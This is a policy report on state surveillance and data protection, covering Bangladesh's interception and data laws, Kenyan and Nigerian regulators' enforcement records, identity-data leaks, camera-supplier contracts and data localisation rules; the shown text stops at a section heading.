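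More recently, an ordinance of early 2026 added procedural safeguards to the state's interception powers under Bangladesh's telecommunications law. Parliament then replaced the ordinance with an act that kept the broad powers and removed many of the provisions on accountability and oversight, according to eight human rights organisations in CADE's *Human rights groups urge Bangladesh to reform surveillance laws*. Taiyeb, who supports the new laws overall, says the act contains checks and balances but concedes that it expands agencies' access. According to Bangla Outlook, Iftekharuzzaman, the head of Transparency International Bangladesh, said that the new digital laws largely revive earlier ones under new names, and that many of the politicians who passed them had suffered under the old versions.

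The African evidence qualifies the warning. Roberts and colleagues found that new laws widening surveillance powers are one cause of weaker privacy, but also that agencies regularly spied outside the law. An agency that already ignores legal limits gains little from a new law, and blocking the law would not stop it. Police in Pakistan scan faces even though the country has no data protection law or public rules on facial recognition. A written law can also give judges something to correct. South Africa's Constitutional Court could demand better safeguards because the interception act set out the existing ones. Germany's main surveillance law goes further and prohibits mass surveillance.

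Jili's warning fits section 24 only in part. Bangladesh had no general data protection law for its police to break before 2025, so the section did not take away an existing statutory right. But it gave agencies a legal ground to cite, and "public interest" is broad enough to cover routine monitoring. Whether that legalises abuse depends on who checks the agencies' claims. The eight organisations want judges to authorise surveillance and parliament to oversee it more closely. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on surveillance and interception in Bangladesh* (2026) notes that, more than five months after taking office, the government had given little public sign of a broader review. Access Now's open letter, *Supporting a progressive digital reform agenda for Bangladesh*, urges the government to restore the lost safeguards.

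## Whether the regulator can act

Suppose the police in Nairobi stop a man because software has wrongly matched his face to a suspect's, and he complains to Kenya's data protection authority, the ODPC. His complaint may go through receipt, investigation, an order, a fine, an appeal and payment, and it can fail at any stage if the authority lacks staff, money or legal power. He also cannot easily bypass the authority by going to court. Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa* (2025) reports that the High Court dismissed a petition in mid-2025 because the petitioner had not exhausted other remedies, as in Yash Pal Ghai's case over Huduma Namba.

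### Receiving the complaint

Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC) first checks whether a complaint falls within its mandate, as the outgoing commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, explains in allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). It then has 90 days to deal with the complaint, according to the ODPC's *Global Awards Entry Form 2025* (2025). This stage requires little more than an office and someone with the legal authority to run it, but some countries have lacked both for years.

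| Country | Data protection law | Authority | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | November 2019 | Commissioner appointed November 2020 | 1 year |
| Sri Lanka | March 2022 | Board in place August 2023 | 17 months |
| Republic of Congo | October 2019 | Commission inaugurated early 2026 | Over 6 years |
| Madagascar | January 2015 | Members appointed mid-2025 | About 10½ years |
| Central African Republic | 2024 | None by August 2025 | Missed a deadline of January 2025 |

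For ten years, people in Madagascar had rights under a data protection law but no authority to complain to. Governments have little reason to hurry to set one up, since they pay for it and may be among the first bodies it investigates. Nigeria, by contrast, set up a data protection bureau in February 2022, more than a year before its Data Protection Act, so the new law had an office to enforce it from the start.

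An authority needs more than an appointed head to be ready to work. Kassait took office in November 2020, but the ODPC's current deputy commissioner for complaints and investigations was appointed only in July 2022.

### Investigating it

To investigate the false match, the regulator's officer would need to enter the police control room and obtain the alert, the two pictures, the similarity score and the threshold. Controllers do not always cooperate. Tech Hive Advisory reports that Mali's authority fined a company 5 million CFA francs (about US$9,000) for obstructing an inspection of an illegally installed video surveillance system. A police force can refuse more effectively than a company, by claiming that the control room is secret.

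The officer must also understand the software well enough to tell whether the match was a rare accident or resulted from a badly chosen threshold. Such people are hard to keep, and the ODPC lists staff retention among its main risks because private companies also want data protection experts, according to the Office of the Auditor-General's *Report of the Auditor-General on Office of the Data Protection Commissioner*, which contains the ODPC's own annual report and accounts for the year to June 2025.

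*Governance and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Developing Countries* (Okoro, Mackenzie and Radeljić, 2026) reports similar doubts about the capacity of the country's institutions among 27 Nigerian lawyers who answered a questionnaire and seven who joined a focus group. This is weak evidence about the data protection authority because the questions concerned AI regulation in general, the 27 were volunteers from a WhatsApp group of about 400, and all the answers date from 2024.

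### Orders and fines

If the ODPC upholds the complaint, it can issue an enforcement notice setting out what the controller must put right. This works against the police only if the law gives the regulator power over them. Egypt's law excludes police data, and Bangladesh's enforcement body answers to the Prime Minister's Office.

The ODPC can also impose a fine. Kassait says the office considers whether the organisation is a repeat offender, how serious the breach was, how many people it affected and whether the organisation has tried to fix the problem. The number of people affected could make a large difference in a facial recognition case, because a match threshold that is too low affects everyone who walks past the cameras, not only the one person who was falsely matched.

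Kenyan fines go up to 5 million shillings, about US$39,000, according to Capital Business' *ODPC issues 184 compensation orders to data protection complainants* (2026). That would hurt a small lender but is very little compared with the price of a city camera network. Nigeria's ceiling of 2% of annual revenue, reported in allAfrica's *Nigeria*, is a much greater threat to a large company. Neither fine would affect a police force much, because it would move public money from one government account to another. The regulator would help the man more by issuing an order to delete the false alert, raise the threshold or switch off face-matching until the police have completed an impact assessment.

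### Appeals and payment

A controller can appeal an ODPC decision to the High Court, and the ODPC then needs lawyers and money to defend it. The ODPC spent 24.7 million shillings on legal expenses in the year to June 2025. In the performance table of its report, it lists 89 litigation matters dealt with that year, but on another page it states that it was not involved in any court case.

Almost all of the ODPC's money comes from the Treasury through the government's ICT department, and the office complains that late payments disrupt its work. The first instalment for 2024/25 arrived on 14 August, six weeks into the financial year, and the last on 30 June, the year's final day. These delays make it hard to plan an investigation, let alone a long court case against another part of the government.

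Collecting fines seems to be harder than imposing them. The accounts record only 754,454 shillings (about US$5,800) from fines and penalties in 2024/25 and nothing the year before, although a single fine can be more than six times that amount. Some fines may have been small or under appeal. During the year the ODPC drew up an "execution policy", presumably on how to enforce its decisions.

Compensation may matter more to complainants than fines. Capital Business reports that the ODPC had issued 184 compensation orders by January 2026. But complainants benefit only if the controller pays, so the number of payments would measure success better than the number of orders.

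### What two authorities have to work with

The ODPC had a budget of 860.3 million shillings in 2024/25, about US$6.7 million. The Auditor-General's office found that the ODPC's two employees with disabilities made up about 2% of its workforce, which implies a staff of roughly 100. The ODPC received 2,071 complaints and resolved 1,988 of them within the year. It also reviewed 76 impact assessments and 81 data breaches, registered 6,965 controllers and processors, and wrote eight guidance notes, so only some of its staff can have worked on complaints.

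The ODPC spent 149.3 million shillings on advertising, printing and awareness campaigns, compared with 42.1 million on investigations and enforcement, not counting salaries. Some publicity is necessary, because people who have never heard of the authority do not complain to it. But shifting a modest amount from publicity to casework could pay for several specialists in facial recognition.

Nigeria's authority serves more than 230 million people, over four times as many as Kenya's. The annual report of the Nigeria Data Protection Commission (2026) has no chapter on the commission's finances or staffing, so the two authorities can be compared only partly. The report's headline figures cover the wider industry, including the number of certified data protection officers and the income of compliance firms.

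| | Kenya, year to June 2025 | Nigeria, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Budget of KSh 860.3 million | "Compliance revenue" of ₦4.99 billion, which is not a budget |
| Staff | Roughly 100 | No headline figure |
| Complaints received | 2,071 | No headline figure |
| Cases | 101 formal decisions | 146 investigations |
| Public-sector checks | 31 of 46 audits | 42 of 2,224 audit returns |

The Nigerian revenue comes to about US$3.3 million. Digital Times Nigeria gives a slightly higher figure, ₦5.2 billion, and describes it as compliance fees and sanctions that went to the federal government. The revenue is therefore a poor measure of what the commission can spend.

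### Kenya's enforcement record

By January 2026 the ODPC had received 9,061 complaints since it opened, according to *Kenya’s ODPC issues 184 compensation orders in privacy complaints milestone*, a blog post by the software vendor SayMine. Capital Business reports 357 determinations (formal decisions on complaints), 134 enforcement notices and 20 penalty notices by the same date. Roughly one complaint in 25 therefore led to a determination. Most of the others must have ended otherwise, for instance because they fell outside the ODPC's mandate or the parties settled.

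A settlement can be quick and satisfactory, but calling it alternative dispute resolution may give the authority too much credit. The ODPC's analysis of its 2024 decisions cites the journalist Anne Ndungu's case against a credit company as an example of such resolution. Ndungu (2025), in *Unauthorised marketing, consent violations top ODPC 2024 Determinations report*, is not sure that the term applies to her case.

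Fines have become rarer relative to decisions. Between the end of May 2025 and January 2026, total determinations rose from 247 to 357, but total penalty notices rose only from 19 to 20. The ODPC's annual report gives seven penalty notices for 2024/25 in one place and 20 in another. Given the totals above, the larger number is probably a running total since the office opened.

Most of the known cases have little to do with police cameras. Unwanted marketing and violations of consent were the most common issues in the 2024 decisions. DataHub Weekly's *Issue 003 of 2026* (2026) summarises five later decisions, which involved a gym, a landlord, a financial technology firm, geospatial data and a utility. The ODPC found four of the five respondents liable. It dismissed the other complaint, even though the processing had been unlawful, because the respondent had acted quickly to correct the problem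 and kept records of what it did.

### Nigeria's enforcement record

The Nigeria Data Protection Commission reports 117 investigations in 2022, 177 in 2023, 213 in 2024 and 146 in 2025. Other sources give higher counts. Digital Policy Alert reports 230 investigations, Digital Times Nigeria reports 246 concluded investigations, and TechCabal reports that the commission began investigating 1,369 organisations in 2025.

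The figure of 1,369 probably refers to something much lighter than a full investigation. Tech Hive Advisory reports that in mid-2025 the commission gave a group of organisations 21 days to show that they had registered, filed an annual audit, appointed a data protection officer and taken security measures. An authority can send such a letter to a thousand banks and insurers with little effort. The other totals may cover different periods, so the fall from 213 to 146 doesn't necessarily mean that enforcement weakened.

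The 246 concluded investigations led to 11 major enforcement actions. In one of the most prominent, in July 2025, the commission fined the pay-television company MultiChoice Nigeria ₦766.2 million (about US$510,000), partly for sending personal data abroad unlawfully. The fine shows that the commission is willing to confront a large company. But the commission describes its general approach as "restorative rather than punitive", and the law lets it issue warnings or accept a "remedial fee" instead of imposing a penalty.

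### Decisions against public bodies

Neither authority publishes separate totals for public bodies and companies, so their figures don't show how many decisions went against the state. This is a serious omission, but easy to correct, since each authority knows whom it has ruled against.

Kenya's regulator, the ODPC, does audit the state. In 2024/25 it planned 30 audits of public bodies and completed 31. It completed 15 of the 20 audits it had planned for private organisations, some of which could not afford the accredited auditors. These totals only partly show whether the regulator can act, because they do not distinguish between an audit of a ministry's personnel files and one of a police camera network, which are very different. The Huduma Namba case is discouraging on this point, because the Commissioner sided with the government and a judge had to order the impact assessment.

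In Nigeria, fewer than 2% of the 2,224 audit returns in the commission's breakdown by sector came from public bodies, while 897 came from finance. In 2025, President Bola Tinubu directed all ministries and agencies to comply with the Data Protection Act, so the low share is unlikely to reflect doubt about whether the Act applies to them. The commission has put a lot of effort into training officials, including 40,000 civil servants in Benue State and 35 people at the immigration service's command and control centre.

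The commission has since begun to investigate state bodies. According to Mondaq, in 2026 it opened inquiries into an alleged breach at the Corporate Affairs Commission, which registers companies, and into universities and other colleges. Neither inquiry involves the police. The commission's annual report lists unlawful use of security cameras among its main areas of investigation, but the example it gives is a person pointing a camera at a neighbour's apartment.

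### How Kenya chose a new commissioner

Kenya's Data Commissioner serves a single term of six years. In August 2026 the Public Service Commission, which recruits senior officials, advertised for Kassait's successor. Applicants needed a master's degree and at least ten years of relevant experience, according to Capital FM's *Kenya* (2026). The commission received 152 applications and interviewed 13 candidates on 5 October, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). On the commission's recommendation, President William Ruto nominated Lydia Chelagat Sitienei in early November. A parliamentary committee questioned her later that month, and Capital FM reported parliament's approval on 2 December.

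This process makes it fairly difficult to install someone unqualified, because the president chooses from candidates whom another body has recruited and interviewed. The single term also removes one reason for a commissioner to be lenient with the police, since she cannot be reappointed, although she may still want another government job afterwards. The parliamentary vote is a weaker safeguard when the president's allies have a majority.

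Njaaga writes in *Ruto nominates Lydia Chelagat as new Data Commissioner* that Sitienei comes from another state regulator, the Communications Authority, where she was legal director. She therefore knows how a regulator works, and perhaps also how ministries put pressure on one. Kihaki reports in *Data Commissioner nominee pledges tougher privacy enforcement, proposes camera-free church zones* that she promised stricter enforcement.

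At her hearing, she argued that people who attend a church service keep their right to privacy, and she proposed camera-free areas in places of worship. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), which describes the hearing, does not mention police cameras, but her reasoning would apply to them too, since someone who walks past a police camera to reach a mosque has not agreed to let the police record their religion.

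The ODPC's funding is a bigger weakness than its appointment process. The ODPC describes itself in its accounts as an "Independent State Office under the Ministry", and about 94% of its budget comes through that ministry. A government that disliked an investigation could delay the next instalment instead of dismissing the commissioner, and late instalments are already so common that a motive would be hard to prove. The ODPC lists stronger independence and adequate resources among its aims.

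### Should a new authority start with small cases?

Vincent Olatunji, who heads Nigeria's commission, defends a gradual approach. The commission spent its first year on awareness and training before starting what he calls "the era of enforcement", and he points out that the European Union also waited two years before it enforced the GDPR. Kenya's experience supports him up to a point. Kassait recalls that when the ODPC first wrote to institutions, some replied "Who are you?" A little-known authority is unlikely to win a dispute with the police, and if it loses in court, the judgment may narrow its powers for years.

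Small cases also help people directly and can establish useful rules. A resident could later cite the ODPC's ruling on neighbours' cameras in a case against the police.

Complaints alone will not lead the regulator to investigate police use of facial recognition. People notice unwanted text messages and complain about them, but they rarely learn that software has compared their face with a watch list. A camera network that scans half a million faces a day may therefore generate no complaints at all. The regulator has to open such a case on its own initiative, as Kenyan law allows. Its staff also need to know how to test the software's match threshold, which they don't learn from handling cases about marketing messages.

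Waiting also makes a camera system more expensive to change, because changes are cheapest before the government buys it. South Africa's regulator objected to the police tender at that stage. Residents cannot switch to another police force the way they can leave a bank that misuses their data, and only the police can arrest them because of a false match. An authority that leaves the police alone is therefore failing to regulate the data controller that can harm residents most.

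The gradual approach therefore makes sense for an authority's first year or two, but is hard to justify after six. An authority could start with automated traffic fines, which involve little secrecy, rather than with the intelligence services. It could then ask the police for the impact assessment of their next camera purchase. In mid-2025, Togo's authority launched a procedure that requires operators to declare video surveillance in public and private spaces, and some to get permission first, so it can learn about cameras without waiting for complaints. If the police have to declare their cameras too, the authority will at least know where to send its inspectors.

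## Keeping the data secure: leaks, suppliers and storage abroad

Regulators who inspect a police control room also have to check who can open its files, because the police can follow every rule about the purpose and accuracy of data and still fail to keep it secure. In Bangladesh, several leaks of identity records came from people and organisations with authorised access, not from hackers. The foreign companies that build and maintain city camera systems are another weak point, because they may keep access for years.

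### What the security duty requires

Data protection laws usually require "appropriate" security and leave the details to the controller. Wali and Amjad explain that under Bangladesh's Personal Data Protection Act of 2026, security measures must suit the sensitivity of the data and the harm a leak could do, and controllers must test them regularly. The ordinance that preceded the Act required controllers to be able to restore data after an incident, according to the lawyers Mahbub and Jamil.

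In a police control room, this duty starts with access control. Each officer should have a separate account that opens only the records the job requires, so an officer who issues traffic fines can look up number plates but cannot search for faces. The system should also record who made each search, when, and whom they looked up. A log does not stop a corrupt officer, but a supervisor who reads it can trace him afterwards.

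Encryption scrambles stored data so that a thief who takes a disk without the key cannot read it. It does not stop a corrupt officer with a valid login, because the system unscrambles the records for that user. If the police delete old footage, there is less to steal when other protections fail.

In January 2026, Bangladeshi police arrested two election workers on suspicion of selling identity data through social media. One was a computer operator in the election office of Gazaria, a sub-district, but his logins let him view records from the whole country, according to Munshigonj24's *Sensitive NID data sold online, 2 EC officials held* (2026). Access controls that limited him to Gazaria's records would have kept most of the register out of his reach.

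In *When Data Protection Fails to Protect*, Saha, Chan and Sultana (2026) analysed three Bangladeshi ordinances of 2025, on personal data, data governance and cyber security. They found no requirement to log state agencies' access to data under the exemptions for security and policing, so an officer might look someone up without leaving a record. The data protection ordinance did, however, require tamper-evident records, possibly on a blockchain, whenever someone corrected or erased personal data.

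### Who must tell whom about a breach

Kenya's Data Protection Act sets out a typical sequence for breach notification. Suppose a camera supplier discovers on Monday morning that someone has copied face templates from a police server. As the processor, the supplier should tell the police within 48 hours where practicable, which means by Wednesday morning. The police, as the controller, then have 72 hours, until Saturday, to tell the Data Commissioner. They must also write to the people affected within a reasonable period, unless they cannot identify them.

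That exception is large for street cameras, because most of the faces they record belong to passers-by whom the police have never identified. A public announcement of the places and dates would be a sensible substitute for individual letters.

| Country | Telling the regulator | Telling the people affected |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Within 72 hours of learning of the breach | In writing, within a reasonable period |
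| Singapore (richer comparison) | Within 3 days of judging the breach notifiable | When or after telling the regulator, for certain breaches |
| Bangladesh | If "significant damage" is likely; regulations set the deadline | No such duty in published summaries of the law |
| Pakistan | No general duty | No general duty |

Singapore's deadline for reporting a data breach runs from the organisation's own assessment of the breach, so a slow assessment delays every later step, according to the statute text reproduced in Lawplayer's *Personal Data Protection Act 2012 s 26D*. Tanzania has also tightened its notification duties through an act and regulations. The law firm Clyde & Co explains them to companies in *Notification obligations arising from personal data breaches in Tanzania* (2026).

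Accounts conflict on whether Bangladesh's new law requires breach notification. IANS, retelling an article in The Daily Star, reports that it does not. The law probably does require notifying the regulator, since Wali and Amjad describe that duty under the Act, and Mahbub and Jamil describe the same duty under the earlier ordinance. But neither summary mentions a duty to tell the people affected, so the criticism seems justified on that point.

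### A register with 186 users

Bangladesh's Election Commission stores identity data on more than 120 million people and lets other organisations verify details against it. By May 2025, 186 public and private organisations had this access, according to The Daily Ittefaq's *EC halts services for 2 organisations* (2025).

In February 2025, the commission announced that five of these organisations had passed national ID data to third parties, according to Prothom Alo's *NID data leak* (2025). (IANS wrongly dates the announcement to 2026.) The five were the health directorate, UCB Bank's payment service Upay, the Chattogram port authority, the Department of Women Affairs and the finance ministry's budget and accounting system. The Daily Star's *5 organisations leak NID data to third parties* reported that the commission demanded explanations from all five.

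In May 2025 the commission suspended two more users over leaks: BRAC Bank and Ansar-VDP, a paramilitary auxiliary force. BSS's *EC halts NID verification services of BRAC Bank, Ansar-VDP* (2025) reports that teams assigned to routine monitoring discovered the leaks. Monitoring therefore works to some extent, though it caught these leaks only after data had left the register.

Any user of a shared register can leak its data, so the risk grows with the number of users. Suppose each of the 186 organisations has a 1% chance of leaking data in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one leaks is then 1 − 0.99^186, or about 85%. With ten users it would be under 10%. The assumed 1% is rather low, since the commission caught seven organisations, nearly 4% of the total, within about three months.

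Connecting street cameras to such a register makes each leak more harmful. A stolen video clip alone shows an unknown woman at a junction, but a thief who can also search the register by face learns her name and perhaps her address. The connection also opens the register to another large user, a control room staffed in shifts around the clock. People who never walk past a camera share the extra risk, because their records are in the same register and they usually cannot withdraw them.

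None of the Bangladeshi leaks is known to have involved street cameras. Pakistan has gone further in combining street cameras with identity databases. Its identity agency NADRA, which had already suffered a breach affecting 2.7 million people, introduced national face verification in January 2025, partly to help people whose fingerprints cannot be read by scanners. In *How safe is 'safe city'?* (2025), Muhammad Zaman Khan, who directs a law and policy centre, warns that this lays the technical foundation for matching faces in the street to identity files. Khan also reports that Karachi's planned network will link facial recognition from the Chinese company Hikvision directly to criminal databases.

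### The market for Bangladeshi identity data

People in Bangladesh can buy other people's personal data online. Dismislab, a fact-checking group, searched Facebook for "sign copy", the term sellers use for a document with details such as a person's identity number, address, religion and signature or thumbprint. Dismislab's *Data For Sale* reports that 605 posts in one month offered personal information. The group also found ten websites with price lists. According to Prothom Alo, one of these sites supplied a mobile phone's location, with a map link, within 16 minutes of payment. Buyers can use such locations to follow people without cameras.

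Personal data has reached this market through officials' accounts before. In an earlier case, the state's telecommunications monitoring centre noticed an unusual number of logins to its national intelligence platform from an official's account. The Daily Star's *Personal data up for sale online!* reports that the centre traced private information to 789 groups and pages on Facebook, Telegram and WhatsApp, with 3.2 million members and followers. An intelligence platform presumably has stricter security than a sub-district election office, so a police database with thousands of users could be misused in the same way.

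The largest allegation is that identity data on about 110 million citizens was sold illegally. The Anti-Corruption Commission was still investigating and seeking documents in July 2026, according to The Daily Observer's *ACC intensifies investigation into NID's info leak, sold* (2026). If the allegation is true, buyers already have most of the register.

The Election Commission published the final voter list for the February 2026 election in November 2025 and gave candidates PDF copies without photographs. By late May, sellers on Facebook were offering the list for 30 to 250 taka (about US$0.25 to $2), and parts of it were free on Telegram. Prothom Alo's *Voter list being sold on Facebook for Tk 30-250* reports that Dismislab found more than 500 posts from at least 15 accounts, and five paid advertisements. A reporter paid 250 taka and received a link to the nationwide list, which included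 names, parents' names, dates of birth, occupations and permanent addresses.

The commission's spokesman said that a candidate might have shared the files, and speculated that someone had copied them at a computer or photocopy shop. Saha and colleagues use the term "human bridges" for the people who run such shops, as well as relatives and others who help people without a device or the necessary skills use digital services. The data protection ordinance barely mentions these helpers. Its rules assume that people deal directly with the organisations that hold their data.

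Access control and encryption could not protect the list once candidates had opened the files. The commission could have included fewer details, or made each candidate's copy slightly different so that investigators could trace a leak to its source. Punishment is also difficult because the law's fines are designed mainly for institutions, and Prothom Alo found little clarity on how they would apply to someone reselling files through a Facebook page.

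### Four million supermarket customers

Shwapno, Bangladesh's leading supermarket chain, has more than 4 million registered customers. In March 2026, their names, mobile numbers and purchase histories began circulating online. Hackers had demanded US$1.5 million the previous August, and the company refused to pay, according to The Financial Express' *Hackers demand $1.5m ransom in major cyberattack*. Shwapno denied that the hackers had taken sensitive financial information, and said it had strengthened its systems and was working with the police.

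The company's managing director gave confusing accounts of when the leak happened. Jago News' *Shwapno's customer data leaked; hackers seek $1.5m ransom* quotes him as saying that the company had no specific record of the date. In Views Bangladesh's *Shwapno customer database hacked, 40 lakh accounts at risk*, he dates the attack to December and says that the company identified the intrusion only recently, which is hard to reconcile with a ransom demand in August. At that point Shwapno had still issued no public warning to its customers.

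Views Bangladesh's *Legal notice served to Shwapno over customer data leak* reports that on 30 March a Supreme Court lawyer sent Shwapno's parent company a notice alleging gross negligence. An opinion article in Dhaka Tribune puts the number of exposed purchase records at about 270 million, an average of more than 60 per registered customer. A shop may need recent purchases for refunds and loyalty points, but it could have deleted much of the older history. That would have left the hackers with less to publish, though it would not have kept them out.

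### What a notification duty would have changed

Shwapno's customers would have benefited most from a duty to notify them of the theft. Under a rule like Kenya's, they could have heard about it in August or September 2025, about seven months before the data spread online. They could then have been wary of a caller who knew what they had bought and asked for a payment code. A report to a working regulator could also have prompted an inspection while the technical evidence was fresh.

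However, the Kenyan deadline runs from when the controller becomes aware of a breach, and Shwapno could have argued that a ransom demand was only a claim by criminals. A better rule would set the deadline from when a company has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, which a credible demand would normally provide. Bangladesh had no general data protection law in August 2025, so no such deadline applied to Shwapno.

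Notification also gives companies a reason to invest in security before an attack, because they would have to admit a failure in public. It might tempt some to pay the hackers and keep quiet, so the penalty for silence must be high enough to deter this. Bangladesh's fines may be too low. Wali and Amjad give a maximum of 2.5 million taka, about US$20,500, or twice that for controllers the government classes as significant. Prothom Alo reports a fine of 1 to 2% of annual turnover, but it may have used the old rule, since Mahbub and Jamil give the same percentages for the 2025 ordinance. For a chain with more than 800 shops, a flat fine of US$20,500 would be a minor expense.

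Notification would have helped people in the identity register much less. Employees who sold data would not have reported themselves, so the Election Commission would still have had to find the leaks. It might then have learned from the access logs whose records the seven organisations had looked up, and those people could have watched for fraud. Telling every voter that the voter list was on sale would have been less useful, since voters cannot change their dates of birth or their parents' names.

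Shoprite, Africa's largest supermarket chain, warned its customers about a ransomware attack, whereas Shwapno's customers received no warning. Shoprite told customers in Eswatini, Namibia and Zambia that the attackers might have obtained their names and identity numbers, according to TechRadar's *Africa's biggest supermarket hit by ransomware attacks*. TechRadar mentions no fine or court case. Namibia still has only a data protection bill, so customers there had no data protection authority to complain to.

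### Loans, maintenance and secret contracts

A city's contract with its camera supplier largely determines who can access the footage. Lenders influence that contract too, because a government must spend a tied loan on companies from the lender's country. It therefore cannot choose a supplier from elsewhere that offers better terms on data.

Nyabiage reports in *Chinese surveillance tech rolled out in Africa with ZTE, Hikvision and Huawei* that Chinese companies supplied technology to all 11 African countries covered by a 2026 survey from Britain's Institute of Development Studies. Wairagala Wakabi, who co-edited the survey, explains in CIVICUS's *African Governments are Using "Smart City" Systems to Monitor Dissent* that loans from Chinese state-linked banks make the systems affordable at first, but governments then depend on outside companies for maintenance, management and upgrades. Wakabi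 puts Nigeria's known spending at more than US$470 million, Mauritius's at US$456 million and Kenya's at US$219 million.

Maintenance is a privacy problem because engineers often need wide access to find a fault. An engineer who logs in from another country and views live footage is making a cross-border transfer, even if nobody copies a file. But a city that cuts off its supplier may lose the use of its cameras. Nearly half of Lahore's cameras stopped working in 2020 during a dispute with Huawei. A city that wants to exclude foreign engineers must therefore train and pay its own first.

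Secrecy makes the arrangement hard to check. Wakabi says that parliaments and the public rarely know how these systems work, how they store data or who has access. A regulator that has not seen the contract may not know which companies to question.

China is the main source of these systems, but Wakabi writes that companies from Israel, South Korea and the United States also sell surveillance technology in Africa. An American software company, Business Efficiency Solutions, worked with Huawei on the Lahore project. An engineer with an administrator's password can copy a database whichever country the company comes from, so the same contract terms should apply to every supplier.

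Muhammad Zaman Khan proposes several such terms for Pakistan. The country would keep the core data and the encryption keys under independent control, record every access in tamper-evident logs, and let an independent authority audit each system. The government would publish its contracts, blacking out only passwords, and outside experts would test whether anyone can log in from abroad.

A contract could go further and keep the supplier's accounts closed by default. When something breaks, the city would open an account for a few hours, record the session and close it again. The supplier would test new software on invented data, report any breach within a day or two, and return or delete everything when the contract ends. It would also have to hand over the manuals and administrator passwords, so that another company could take over.

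Governments need to demand these terms before they sign the loan, because afterwards the supplier knows that replacing thousands of cameras would cost them far more than dropping their demands.

### The lawsuit over Lahore's data

In August 2021 Business Efficiency Solutions (BES) sued Huawei in the United States, alleging that Huawei had duplicated the Lahore data system abroad and used BES software as "a backdoor from China into Lahore", through which it could extract and manipulate sensitive data. Arab News' *Huawei accused of stealing trade secrets, spying in Pakistan* reports that BES also accused Huawei of stealing its trade secrets, using them in other safe city projects and failing to pay for some of the software. Huawei has denied putting backdoors in its products.

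The dispute had already spent three years in Pakistani courts, according to *U.S. Tech Company Sues Huawei Over Pakistani Project* (Today's General Counsel, 2021). No court is known to have upheld the claim about Lahore's data, and Muhammad Zaman Khan still treated it as an open question in August 2025. The complaint presents only BES's side, and BES had a commercial reason to make its allegations sound serious. Even a duplicate system would not prove spying, because suppliers use copies to test software. The important question is whether the copy contained real data or had a live connection to Lahore.

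Khan argues that Pakistan's way of buying these systems could allow a backdoor, and that this matters more than whether this particular one exists. This is a fair point about procurement, but it should not count as evidence against Huawei. If the Punjab Safe Cities Authority controlled every outside connection and kept complete logs, it could check such an allegation itself and clear a supplier that had done nothing wrong.

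### Sending data abroad

Countries restrict transfers of data abroad because a national regulator usually cannot inspect a server in another country or fine the company that runs it. Most laws allow these transfers only under certain conditions, such as adequate legal protection in the destination or a contract that binds the recipient. Regulators do enforce these conditions. Nigeria, for example, fined MultiChoice in 2025 partly for unlawful transfers abroad. African states have also negotiated common transfer rules in a trade protocol.

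Bangladesh's rules on sending personal data abroad are in section 29 of its data protection law. CCIA (2026), an American technology industry association, quotes the version published in March 2026, shortly before parliament passed the Act. Under that version, a controller could send classified personal data abroad with the person's consent, for a contract to which the person was a party, or, also with consent, for matters such as the person's education or immigration. The destination also had to have suitable technology for protecting the data.

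People on a street have neither consented nor signed a contract, so the police could not use consent or contract as grounds for sending footage to a foreign supplier. They would need another legal ground or the Act's exemption for security and crime control. Wali and Amjad add that the Act restricts large unauthorised transfers of biometric identifiers, including facial recognition data.

CCIA, which represents companies that profit from moving data freely, wants more grounds for transfers. But its complaint that the law sets no criteria for "suitable" technology is reasonable, because neither a company nor a resident can predict which countries would qualify. CCIA also objects to section 29(7), under which the regulator can order an organisation to move its data off a cloud service within 60 days after a breach that threatens the national interest or public security. That power could help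 residents if a police supplier used an insecure foreign cloud. However, the section provides no independent judicial review, and the regulator works under the Prime Minister's Office, so the government could also use the power to pressure a company that resisted its demands.

### Bangladesh's change to its storage rule

Data localisation requires organisations to keep data, or a copy of it, inside the country. Mahbub and Jamil, who read the approved draft of Bangladesh's November 2025 ordinance, report that its localisation rule covered all "confidential" and "restricted" data. Confidential data included biometric data and people's real-time location, so the rule would have covered a police database of face templates.

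The government narrowed the rule on 5 February 2026. Since then, organisations have had to keep a synchronised real-time copy of data in Bangladesh only if the data is restricted or comes from critical information infrastructure, according to DigiBanglaTech's *Bangladesh Enforces Personal Data Protection Ordinance with Local Storage Mandate* (2026). Digital Policy Alert specifies that the rule concerns data stored in the cloud. Data is restricted if it may affect matters such as national security, public order or fundamental rights, and officials can add to the category. Face templates would therefore be covered only if they met that description or if the government designated the police system as critical infrastructure.

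The government's press secretary said the change was a response to concerns from Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company. He also hoped it would attract investment in data and cloud services, according to The Daily Star's *Govt eases data localisation rules*. Even the narrower rule may since have been removed. CCIA writes that the March 2026 text removed the localisation mandates, though this could be a loose description of the February change.

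Local storage has advantages. The country's regulator can inspect the servers, and a foreign court has less power over them. If a supplier abroad goes bankrupt or cuts off a city in a payment dispute, the city still has its data. But a rule that only requires a copy to be kept in the country still allows the supplier to keep another abroad and foreign engineers to log in to the local one. Who controls the encryption keys and the supplier's accounts often matters more than where the data is stored.

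Bangladesh's own leaks show the limits of localisation. The Election Commission controls the data centre that holds the identity register, but organisations and officials inside the country still leaked the records. Storing data locally can also add a target for hackers. TIB's *Personal Data Protection Act Review* (2024), written by Transparency International Bangladesh and the free-expression group Article 19 about an earlier draft, warned that local storage could create a single point of access for hackers or government surveillance. It also doubted that the country had the same security expertise and resources as the large international cloud companies.

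The location of the servers hardly affects the state's access to police footage, since the police already hold it. Location matters much more for data that companies hold, such as messages and phone records, which an agency could combine with camera footage to work out whom a person met. The Daily Star's *Data Localisation and Data Protection in Bangladesh* raises particular concern about civil society groups and journalists who store their files abroad. A foreign company can refuse an informal request from the Bangladeshi police or insist on a court order, which would be much harder for the staff of a data centre in Dhaka.

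The legal threshold for such requests is low. Saha and colleagues point out that the Cyber Security Ordinance of 2025 let authorities obtain traffic data, which shows who contacted whom and when, if they had "reason to believe" that an offence had occurred or might occur. Requiring a judge's approval for these requests would benefit residents more than any rule on where companies keep their servers.

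## How city surveillance data has been misused

The best-documented misuse of surveillance data in lower-income countries is insiders leaking or selling it. Governments have also been reported to use city cameras against their opponents, which is more serious, but the evidence is weaker. Many of these reports trace back to one study, *Smart City Surveillance in Africa*, which Britain's Institute of Development Studies (IDS) published in March 2026.

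### The study of 11 African countries

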